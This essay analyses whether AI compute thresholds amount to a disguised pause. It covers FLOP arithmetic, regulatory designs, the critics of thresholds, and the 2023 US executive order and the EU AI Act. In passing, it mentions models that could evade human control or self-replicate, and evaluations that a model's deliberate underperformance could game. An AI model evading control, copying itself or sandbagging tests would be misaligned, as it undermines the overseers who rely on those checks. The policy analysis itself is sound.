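# Are Compute Thresholds a Disguised Pause on AI Development?

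## How compute thresholds work and how one could halt AI development

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set by law. Developers who use more than that amount to train an AI model face duties or prohibitions that don't apply below it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations. An executive order that US President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 had one of 10^26, until Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, lawmakers and campaigners have used similar numbers for purposes ranging from making companies publish their safety tests to forbidding larger models.

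Some critics call these thresholds a disguised pause on AI development. This implies that a given measure would halt or slow AI, that its authors want this, and that they hide that aim. The first claim is the easiest to check because it depends on what a rule requires and some arithmetic, not on anyone's motives.

### Counting the operations

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Each arithmetic step in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

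That total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 20,000 such chips would need about half a year to reach 10^26 FLOP. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of a chip's top speed.

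A simpler estimate needs no knowledge of the chips:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass, which runs a token through the model, takes about two (a multiplication and an addition). The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about four more.

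In July 2024, for example, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the same figure. That is almost four times the European threshold and 38% of the American one. Meta could have done this calculation before training began, which is a large part of why compute thresholds appeal to regulators.

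In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model that a developer had officially reported above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the main public database of training runs, now lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is fifty times the European threshold and five times the American one.

It isn't always clear which computation should count toward a threshold. Developers first do one large run, called pre-training, and then refine the model in several smaller stages. A recital of the EU AI Act includes those stages in the total, along with the computation used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation when they wrote. That reason has weakened as companies have put more computation into teaching models to reason after pre-training.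 A twofold difference in the count matters little when thresholds are ten times apart, but it matters a good deal to a company just under one.

### What the law attaches to the number

The same 10^26 threshold can be used in a disclosure rule or a ban. Under a reporting threshold, a developer must disclose, test or assess, but may continue training. Under Biden's order, for example, a company planning a training run above the threshold had to notify the government, describe how it protected the model's weights (the trained parameters) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model.

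Under a licensing threshold, a developer needs an agency's permission to train a model with more than a set amount of compute, and the agency can refuse. A company planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have to apply and wait for approval, much as the builder of a nuclear reactor does.

Under a compute cap, developers cannot apply for permission to exceed the limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sketches a cap in which states prohibit all training above a set amount of compute, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and verify one another's compliance. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that openly favours halting the race to more capable AI.

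Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities on purpose, for example by letting the largest permitted training run only double each year when it would otherwise grow fivefold. A pause is a temporary or indefinite stop to training more capable models, such as the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for in an open letter in March 2023. Whether a compute threshold produces either result depends on what happens when a training run crosses it, so knowing that a bill contains a FLOP figure is almost no help in judging whether the bill is a pause.

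Barnett does identify one real connection between regulating AI and halting it, writing that the infrastructure for steering or slowing AI is "largely the same as the infrastructure required to halt it". A government able to see every large training run on its territory has most of what it needs to stop one, and a sceptic may fairly raise this against a plan to inspect chips and data centres. The objection is much weaker against a duty to publish a safety policy. Barnett acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring of training runs may not be relevant to rules that rely on legal liability or on companies reporting results under their own safety frameworks.

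### Is compute a good guide to danger?

Lawmakers care about harm, which an operation count measures only indirectly. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, or prediction error, in a fairly regular way that researchers describe with scaling laws. Lower loss tends to come with more capabilities, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it misbehaves. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these links is perfect and that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

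Heim and Koessler defend using compute anyway on practical grounds. It is easy to calculate, and a developer knows it roughly before training starts. A cloud company can confirm it without learning how the model works. They put the computing cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million in 2024, so a high threshold also leaves out students and most startups. Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly, but they come late, are expensive, and can be gamed by a company that has its model underperform. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only as a first filter to pick out the few models worth examining, and let the results of that examination determine any restrictions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) explains the concern behind such a filter: more capable models may have dangerous abilities that nobody has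 yet seen in existing ones.

Heim and Koessler also hold that cruder measures should trigger milder and less final consequences. By that standard, a compute cap is about the worst use of a threshold, because it attaches the heaviest consequence to the crudest measure. The most careful academic defence of thresholds therefore gives little support to using them for a halt.

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), policy analyst Dean Ball argued that compute thresholds work less well than size thresholds for banks. Banks generally want to grow, so a rule that applies above a certain size will keep applying to big banks. Compute is a cost, so AI firms would look for ways to get the same model from fewer operations even if no regulator existed, and a threshold gives them one more reason. If regulators raise the threshold to keep up with the frontier, smaller models with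 last year's frontier abilities will fall below it. If they leave it near 10^26 operations, falling prices will bring much of the industry under a rule meant for a few giants. Ball still accepted reporting requirements at the frontier, but objected to basing the regulation of models on a compute threshold.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, went further and called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of the essay presents evidence that a model's size was becoming a less reliable guide to its ability. Aya 23 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. On one public leaderboard, the best score for models of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker also pointed out that no government had explained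 why it set its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and that two models with equal FLOP counts get the same treatment even if only one has had safety training.

Distillation and inference can both produce capable models that stay below a training-compute threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the larger one's ability with far less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using about 3% of its teacher's training compute. Inference is the computation a model uses when it answers. A model that works through a problem at length, or tries it many times and keeps the best attempt, can outperform a larger model that answers at once. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing threshold regimes and finds none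 that attaches a duty to inference. It suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a single pass might take only 10^24 with enough repeated sampling and reasoning. These figures are illustrative, but there is little dispute that more inference can make up for less training. Ball thought OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in September 2024, would probably have fallen outside a California bill written to cover the next generation of frontier models.

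Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* answered some of these objections. It argued that without the filter, every new model would need expensive danger tests, which startups could not afford, though the largest companies could. It suggested that legislators could also count compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or cover any model as capable as those above the threshold. Ball had warned in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that a developer might split a training run among several data centres to stay below a limit at each one. Transformer replied that hardly any firm would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it.

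Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, feared that rules keyed to pre-training would become less effective because pre-training seemed to be reaching its limits. Reasoning has since become central, which supports this concern, but frontier training compute has still grown fivefold a year on average since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). A fixed FLOP figure is a bad marker for a fixed level of danger, but it still works reasonably well for finding the handful of companies doing the largest training runs.

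The leaks also count against the charge that thresholds are a disguised pause. If developers can reach the same abilities while staying below the threshold, it does not stop AI. A critic cannot consistently claim that companies will easily stay under a threshold and that the same threshold will halt the industry. The two complaints are compatible only if someone keeps lowering the threshold.

### Four routes from a threshold to a stop

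One way a compute threshold could halt AI development is by triggering a safety standard that nobody can meet. Suppose a law lets a company train a model with more than 10^26 operations only if it first proves that the model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. Heim and Koessler note that it is hard to prove a model lacks a capability, because a tester who fails to draw it out may have asked in the wrong way. Until the science improves, the law could therefore work as a ban without formally being one. A duty to run specified tests and publish the results could not have this effect, because any competent company can comply whatever the tests show. A statute's effect therefore depends heavily on whether it demands certainty, reasonable care or only disclosure, and on whether the duty applies before training, before release or afterwards.

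An agency could halt development more visibly by refusing permits. This requires a licensing threshold, because a regulator that only receives reports has no permit to refuse. If the law forbids training until a permit is granted and sets no deadline for the decision, an understaffed agency can also stop a project by not reviewing the application. Agency inaction would not stop a project if the law let the developer proceed after, say, thirty days without an objection. The grounds for refusal, the deadline and the right of appeal are therefore better indicators of whether a licensing bill conceals a halt than the number of FLOP.

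Legislators may also let an agency tighten the rule later. Biden's order told the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly, and the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold by delegated act, without a new law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) shows why this power can look sinister to outsiders. The paper openly seeks a way to pause AI development, with the subtitle "Building the Pause Button" and references to "pause thresholds". It recommends that regulators be able to revise these thresholds quickly, and cites the European mechanism as an example.

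But the power to move a threshold doesn't include the power to change what it triggers. If the Commission lowered its threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 operations, more companies would have to assess and report, but they could all go on training. An agency could block training if it had the power to turn a reporting duty into a licensing requirement or to lower a cap on compute. Regulators can also have legitimate reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Heim and Koessler would lower it as training becomes more efficient, because equally dangerous models could then be trained with fewer operations. They would raise it if models above it turned out to be harmless or if it began to cover small firms.

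The remaining way a threshold could halt development is for its number to stay fixed or be lowered while frontier models use more compute. A fixed reporting threshold would only cover more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Many more developers would have to file reports and the regulator would have a heavy workload, but development could continue. Hooker's remedy was a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of each year's models, so it cannot tighten through neglect. A fixed compute cap, however, becomes more restrictive every year without anyone amending it, and the size of that effect can be calculated.

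### The arithmetic of a fixed cap

AI models improve because developers use more compute and use it more efficiently. Researchers measure both together as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold.

If training compute were capped exactly at the frontier, its fourfold annual growth would end, but the threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency would continue. Because the two growth rates multiply, we compare them using logarithms, and log 3 divided by log 12 is 0.44. Progress would continue at about 44% of its former rate, so an advance that used to take one year would take about two years and three months. This is fairly strong pacing, but AI models would keep improving.

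To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall as fast as efficiency rises. If efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to shrink by a factor of 27 over three years, to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took ten times that much compute.

The rates of four and three are round figures for illustration. Epoch AI now estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave a best guess that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Recalculating with these rates gives the following.

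| Rates used | Compute growth per year | Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute, no cap | Effective compute, fixed cap | Share of former rate | Cap needed after three years to hold capability still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 4× | 3× | 12× | 3× | 44% | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Low efficiency | 5× | 2× | 10× | 2× | 30% | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Best guess | 5× | 10× | 50× | 10× | 59% | 10^23 |
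| High efficiency | 5× | 50× | 250× | 50× | 71% | 8 × 10^20 |

At the best-guess rate of algorithmic progress, a fixed cap would slow AI less than the illustrative figures suggest, and a cap meant to freeze AI would have to fall much faster. After three years, the falling cap would be 10^23 FLOP, about a third of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. At the high-end rate, the cap would be so low that one A100 chip running at top speed could reach it in about a month, and no inspectorate could enforce that. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate, based on the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level of capability.

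A cap's effect also depends on how it compares with the largest existing runs. The largest known run used 5 × 10^26, so a cap at 10^26 imposed today would set developers back by a factor of five. They would recover that in about eight months if efficiency improved tenfold a year, or in about a year and a half if it improved threefold. A cap at 10^28 would have no effect at first, and would begin to bind after almost two years if compute kept growing fivefold a year.

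All of these rates are uncertain. Ho warns that published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks stop being informative over time. The fivefold figure is an average over six years, and Ho noted in the same article that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If that continued, a cap would reduce progress by less than the table implies.

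A more basic problem is that the sum assumes efficiency improves at the same rate regardless of scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models of an older design, the LSTM, and of the transformer design that replaced it. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and about 29 times less to reach a better level, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the frontier of 2023, they attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the transformer, and a better rule for balancing model size against data. Much of what looks like steady invention may be a few inventions producing larger gains as compute rises. If so, efficiency would improve more slowly once compute stopped rising, the capped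 rates in the table would be too high, and a cap would come closer to a halt than they suggest. However, the evidence is thin for such a large conclusion. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the result depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

Part of the measured gain in efficiency comes from distillation, in which small models learn from larger ones. A binding cap would probably slow this gain too, because developers could not train larger teacher models.

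By contrast, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open model, and estimated how much compute the experiments in each original paper used. About half would have been possible even if no project could use more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Barnett concluded that caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress". The count leaves out failed experiments and closed laboratories' unpublished work, and it gives a minor trick the same weight as the transformer. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the amount was also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a cap might constrain research more in future.

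These findings can be reconciled, because researchers may well be able to discover a method with little compute but need much more to get most of its benefit. In that case, under a fixed cap, researchers would still find most of the same methods, but each would improve AI less. AI would keep improving more slowly than the rate in the table, though nobody yet knows how much more slowly.

People who want an actual halt propose more than a fixed compute threshold. In the regime Barnett describes, the threshold falls as efficiency improves, inspectors monitor the chips, and states also restrict research that would make training more efficient or easier to spread across many sites. Barnett thinks some restriction of research would be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months. Such provisions take up a lot of space in a legal text and are hard to mistake for a reporting rule.

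## Who calls thresholds a disguised pause, and what the charge asserts

Few critics of compute thresholds have made the full charge, which combines three claims: the measure would halt or slow AI, the people who wrote it want this, and they are hiding that aim. Some of these claims can be true without the others. A senator who introduces a bill with "pause" in its text isn't hiding the aim, and a clumsy lawmaker might slow AI without wanting to. Critics have much more often written that thresholds would strangle innovation, that "doomers" are behind them, or that they amount to a ban. Critics who write this usually make only one or two of the three claims and leave readers to infer the rest.

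### The accusation from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, people who wanted a pause mostly asked for one openly, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, did not suggest that anyone was hiding that aim. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), he discussed the Future of Life Institute's open letter alongside proposals to cap the size of models that developers could build without a regulator's approval. He thought that approval rules would greatly limit innovation and that pauses were futile because most nations would not agree to them.

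Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, was more suspicious. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's debate, she described an "influence operation" backed by technology billionaires and growing pressure on policymakers to "surveil and criminalize AI development". But in her account, the call for a moratorium was public, and lobbyists carried it from the media to politicians. Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, a newsletter's summary of two of her longer articles, comes closer to alleging concealment. It refers to safety groups' "public (and not-so-public) agendas" and reports her claim that they tested messages to manipulate opinion. The phrase about agendas is the newsletter's own wording. The summary describes the groups' aim as severe legal restriction of AI research and doesn't mention thresholds.

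The charge came closest to being made in full during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2024. The bill would have imposed safety duties and liability on developers of very large models, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Brian Chau, who headed a lobby group called the Alliance for the Future, attacked the bill in a series of articles. In *Block SB 1047*, published in From the New World, he noted that one co-sponsor, the Center for AI Safety, feared human extinction from AI. He concluded that the bill was "designed to harm AI research itself", a claim about both its effect and its aim.

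Chau also alleged "deception" and "dirty tricks" in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, but over the handling of amendments. He thought Wiener had deliberately held back concessions until August, and that the Center had advertised the "elimination" of a regulatory office that the amendments had only renamed. That month he also wrote, in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, that the AI safety movement "has pushed to pause AI research".

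Chau combined the three claims in a later essay, From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety*. He wrote that the bill's supporters had responded to the backlash by presenting it as a bill about bioterrorism "rather than a bill about slowing down AI research itself". At the national level, he similarly accused effective altruists, members of a charitable movement whose donors fund much of the work on AI risk, of recasting the case for laws to slow or stop AI in the language of national security. But even in this essay, he did not single out the compute threshold as the disguise. He had earlier objected that the 10^26 figure was a "moving target" that would affect more companies every year.

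As evidence, Chau quoted MIRI's remark that many people at other organisations agreed with it but gave a "watered-down version of the message" in public. This deserves some weight because MIRI belongs to the movement he was accusing. But it is second-hand testimony about unnamed people, from an organisation that benefits if its views seem widely shared. The words he quoted also don't mention SB 1047 or thresholds, and advocates may understate their fears in public without secretly intending a bill to halt AI development.

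Dean Ball made a different accusation. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, he argued that the movement wanted power, and summarised most of its recommendations as "put us in charge of AI development and AI chips". He also attributed the reporting thresholds in Biden's executive order to "doomer thought". Four months earlier, in Hyperdimensional, he had explained thresholds as the choice of officials who were caught off guard by generative AI and wanted a simple number that would make the industry "legible" to the state, an idea he took from James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. Neither explanation involves a hidden pause, and both may be right, since officials in a hurry could have adopted the number that advocates offered them.

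At the end of 2024, Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt's *2024* that safety groups had "sought to ban currently existing AI models". The proposals she listed are more varied. The Center for AI Safety had proposed banning open-source models above 10^23 FLOP, and the International Center for Future Generations wanted to prohibit open-sourcing advanced models at 10^25 or more. The Future of Life Institute had proposed stringent regulation above 10^25, not a ban. The list is also poor evidence of concealment, because some of the proposals were openly restrictive. The Center for AI Policy had said its goal was a "strict licensing regime", Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture had asked for a cap of 10^24, and a plan called *A Narrow Path* had proposed a 20-year pause.

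After the veto, California's legislators took up SB 53, a milder bill centred on reporting. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that AI companies still opposed the bill as the first step down a slippery slope. OpenAI warned that it could become the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to a California environmental law that critics blame for obstructing housing. This warning was a prediction about the bill's later effects and did not depend on anyone having a secret plan.

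David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, made a different argument in September 2026. When the leading labs were discussing slower development, he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to go ahead. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) recounts that he also told the companies to "stop pretending" they needed anyone's permission. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability to discipline them, not an approval regime. Sacks was thus accusing the labs of using a pause they could start themselves as a reason to ask for something else. He also said, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". In October he objected that a 10^25 threshold would burden startups (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches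 Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

By then, some critics were claiming that openly declared pauses were a disguise for something else. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill that declared a pause on advanced AI. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), by Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, suggested that the "true purpose" of Sanders's AI bills was government control of the technology and the firms that develop it. Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'* called the moratorium campaign a "Trojan Horse" for political censorship.

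| Accuser | Effect claim | Aim claim | Concealment claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer, 2023 | Approval rules would limit innovation | Some people openly want a pause | None |
| Weiss-Blatt in Techdirt, 2023–2024 | Strict rules would strangle innovation | Safety groups want to restrict or criminalise AI development | Partial: an "influence operation" |
| Chau in From the New World, 2024 | SB 1047 would slow AI research | Its supporters want that | Yes: they present it as a bioterrorism bill |
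| Ball, August 2024 | Open frontier models would gradually die | Advocates want control over AI | No hidden pause |
| AI companies in Albergotti, 2025 | Modest rules would lead to onerous ones | None | None |
| Sacks, 2026 | A 10^25 threshold would burden startups | None about a pause | Labs pretend they need permission to slow down |
| Thierer and Thielman in R Street Institute, 2026 | An open pause would damage innovation | Sanders wants government control | Yes, but what he hides is the wish for control |

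### The interests on each side

Weiss-Blatt estimated in 2023 that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI. A year later she put the figure at $1.6 billion, including about $665 million that the Future of Life Institute had obtained from a cryptocurrency donation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, creating a pipeline of staff into AI labs, think tanks and the federal government. According to Ball, the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the movement's main grant-maker, when Wiener asked the center for help with SB 1047. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services under the bill. After the press reported this, he said he would divest.

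The bill's opponents had interests too. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invest in AI startups, each gathered more than a hundred startups' signatures on a letter opposing it. *In DC a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes reporting on a Washington campaign led by IBM and Meta, whose participants included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million pro-AI political committee whose first backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Sacks is a venture capitalist, Chau ran a lobby group, and R Street favours "permissionless innovation" as the default policy for AI.

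An investor in AI startups loses money if a law slows them down, whatever its drafters intended. The investor therefore has a reason to oppose the law, but we learn little from this about the drafters' motives. A grant from a donor who fears extinction also does not show that the recipient wants a pause.

### Other charges against thresholds

Some critics think only that thresholds are bad policy. Ball's April 2024 article made this case without questioning anyone's motives. In early 2026, Thierer told Reason, for an article about state AI laws, that the situation was "grim for defenders of innovation," which is also a complaint about effects. If these critics are right, legislators should drop or change the rules, but it doesn't follow that anyone deceived them.

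Others object that thresholds would ban open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The Center for AI Safety's proposal at 10^23 FLOP would have banned them directly, and Ball expected SB 1047's liability rules to have the same effect gradually. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that many critics feared the bill would damage open models. It also reported Wiener's reply that amendments had limited key duties to models under the developer's control. A ban on publishing weights would not be a pause, because OpenAI and Google could continue to train larger models and keep the weights private.

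The charge that thresholds protect incumbents is harder to combine with the charge of a hidden halt, because the largest labs do the largest training runs and so have the most to lose from a limit on those runs. Chau nevertheless argued that SB 1047 would both entrench large companies and harm AI research. Both could be true if compliance slowed every developer but slowed small firms most, or if a halt left the leading labs with the best models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported in December that Sacks expected the better-funded labs to gain an edge, so his version of the charge involves no halt.

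### The first-step argument

The best case for the charge is more careful than most of these articles. It can be set out as follows:

1. Some advocates of AI safety want a pause.
2. An open pause lacked political support.
3. A compute threshold creates machinery that a pause would need.
4. Legislators or officials can tighten that machinery later.
5. Therefore, a modest threshold bill is a first step towards a pause, and its authors are hiding the later steps.

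Some advocates clearly want a pause, but they are not necessarily the people behind a particular bill. The California Senate's analysis of SB 1047 lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action as co-sponsors. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, describes Economic Security as a generic progressive non-profit that wanted public computing power for academics. Chau inferred from the Center's fear of extinction that it wanted to obstruct research, but someone with that fear might want a pause, safety tests or legal liability. Hendrycks had become an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI in 2023, and wanting to make frontier AI safer would explain this more easily than wanting to stop it. One commentator who had been hostile to the bill concluded in Accountable AI's *SB 1047* that the amended version was "not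 simply a vehicle" for billionaire-funded doomers.

The public has supported a pause much more than legislators have. Longterm Wiki's *Pause AI* reports about 70% support in American polls but no documented policy victories for PauseAI, a protest movement that openly campaigns for a pause. House Speaker Mike Johnson still opposed a moratorium in September 2026. Advocates therefore had a reason to ask legislators for less than they wanted, though that reason has weakened. Sanders now calls for a pause in the Senate, and told CNN that AI had been a major issue in the midterm elections, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Having a reason to hide their goal is also weak evidence that advocates hid it, especially when the Future of Life Institute and others were publicly asking for pauses throughout the period.

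The claim about machinery is partly right. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says policymakers could use compute to see who is developing AI, to allocate resources, or to enforce restrictions. A reporting threshold helps with the first. Enforcing a cap takes far more machinery. *Keep the Future Human*, which openly proposes limits on training and inference compute, describes chips that perform a set amount of computation and then need new permission, so that an authority can switch a model off by withholding permission. SB 1047 fell between the two. It placed duties on cloud providers and required developers to be able to shut down models they controlled, but the California Assembly's analysis stated that the bill neither created a licensing regime nor banned AI above a compute threshold.

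The charge can mean that a threshold could be used for a pause, or that the people who set it intend one. A list of large training runs would help a government that wanted to stop them, but it would also help one that wanted to know which developer to contact after an accident. Similarly, a land register would help a government that wanted to confiscate land, but governments usually keep registers to settle ownership and collect tax. Quoting a researcher on what compute controls make possible does not show what the researcher wants to do with them, let alone what a legislator wants.

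Legislators can tighten almost any law, so what matters is how easily they can do it. The Assembly's analysis noted that only the legislature could change SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold. When legislators amended SB 53, they removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers it covered and left a state department to make recommendations instead. They also dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million (California Assembly, 2025). According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, SB 53 focused on transparency, whereas SB 1047 had imposed liability. California's second attempt was therefore weaker than its first, and Trump revoked Biden's federal reporting threshold. A reader of Hyperdimensional commented that slippery slopes "can often slip both ways", because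 a rich industry can lobby for looser rules.

A few years may be too short to rule out a slow increase in regulation. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball argued that it was "all too easy" for governments to add one more disclosure form or impact assessment. He also thought some disappointed supporters of the bill were threatening to join unions and technology critics in a much broader campaign. That might well produce more regulation, but Ball expected regulation of how AI is used, which differs from a limit on training.

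The conclusion of the first-step argument does not follow from its premises. They show that someone who wanted a pause could find a threshold useful, but not that the people who wrote any given threshold intended a pause or hid that intention. The companies' objection to SB 53 is easier to defend because it does not depend on anyone's motives. A modest law can lead later legislators to pass a much stricter one, even if the people who wrote the first law would have opposed it.

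## Two thresholds that took effect: the 2023 US executive order and the EU AI Act

Two compute thresholds have been in force long enough to compare these fears with what happened. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which lasted less than fifteen months, contained what Pistillo and colleagues call the first living example of a compute threshold. The EU AI Act's duties for the largest models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

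### What developers had to report under the US order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting rules, printed in the Federal Register (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. They concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, by automating cyberattacks or by evading human control. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, three numbers determined who had to report:

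- 10^26 operations to train any model
- 10^23 operations to train a model mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins
- 10^20 operations per second, as a theoretical maximum, for a cluster of linked machines in one data centre

A company that had crossed either of the first two thresholds, or planned to, had to tell the government about its current and planned training and how it protected that training from attack. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how it secured them, the results of red-team tests that followed federal guidance, and its safety measures. Until that guidance existed, the company had to include the results of any tests it had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not set a passing score for models. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster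 above the third threshold had to report its location and total computing power.

The order did not bar training or require developers to get a permit, and an alarming test result led only to a report. The nearest thing to a ban applied to cloud computing abroad. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models, and to stop foreign resellers from offering their services unless the resellers also reported such customers.

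The 10^26 FLOP threshold was well above the largest models at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train by outside estimates, a fifth of the threshold. The cluster threshold was equivalent to about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000, according to press reports. The threshold for biological models was much stricter. xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model from 2023, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the threshold. An American company building a similar model would have had to report it from the start.

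Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The following month, xAI released Grok 3, the first model that outside estimates put clearly above 10^26 FLOP. The order therefore didn't last long enough to show much about how a reporting rule would affect an industry with many models above the line. Its text is much better evidence, because it gave officials no way to refuse or delay a training run. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's own 2026 order on advanced AI resemble tasks in Biden's.

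### RAND's part in the drafting

Suspicion about the order's aims centred on RAND, a large think tank that has advised the American government since the 1940s. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND researchers had been key influences on the order's requirements, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist grant-maker. Politico described RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and its senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, as "well-known effective altruists" who had worked together in Biden's White House. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* summarises the Politico article.

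Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited the same article in a hostile letter to Matheny. According to the letter, Politico had found that Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the thresholds. Cruz added that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order.

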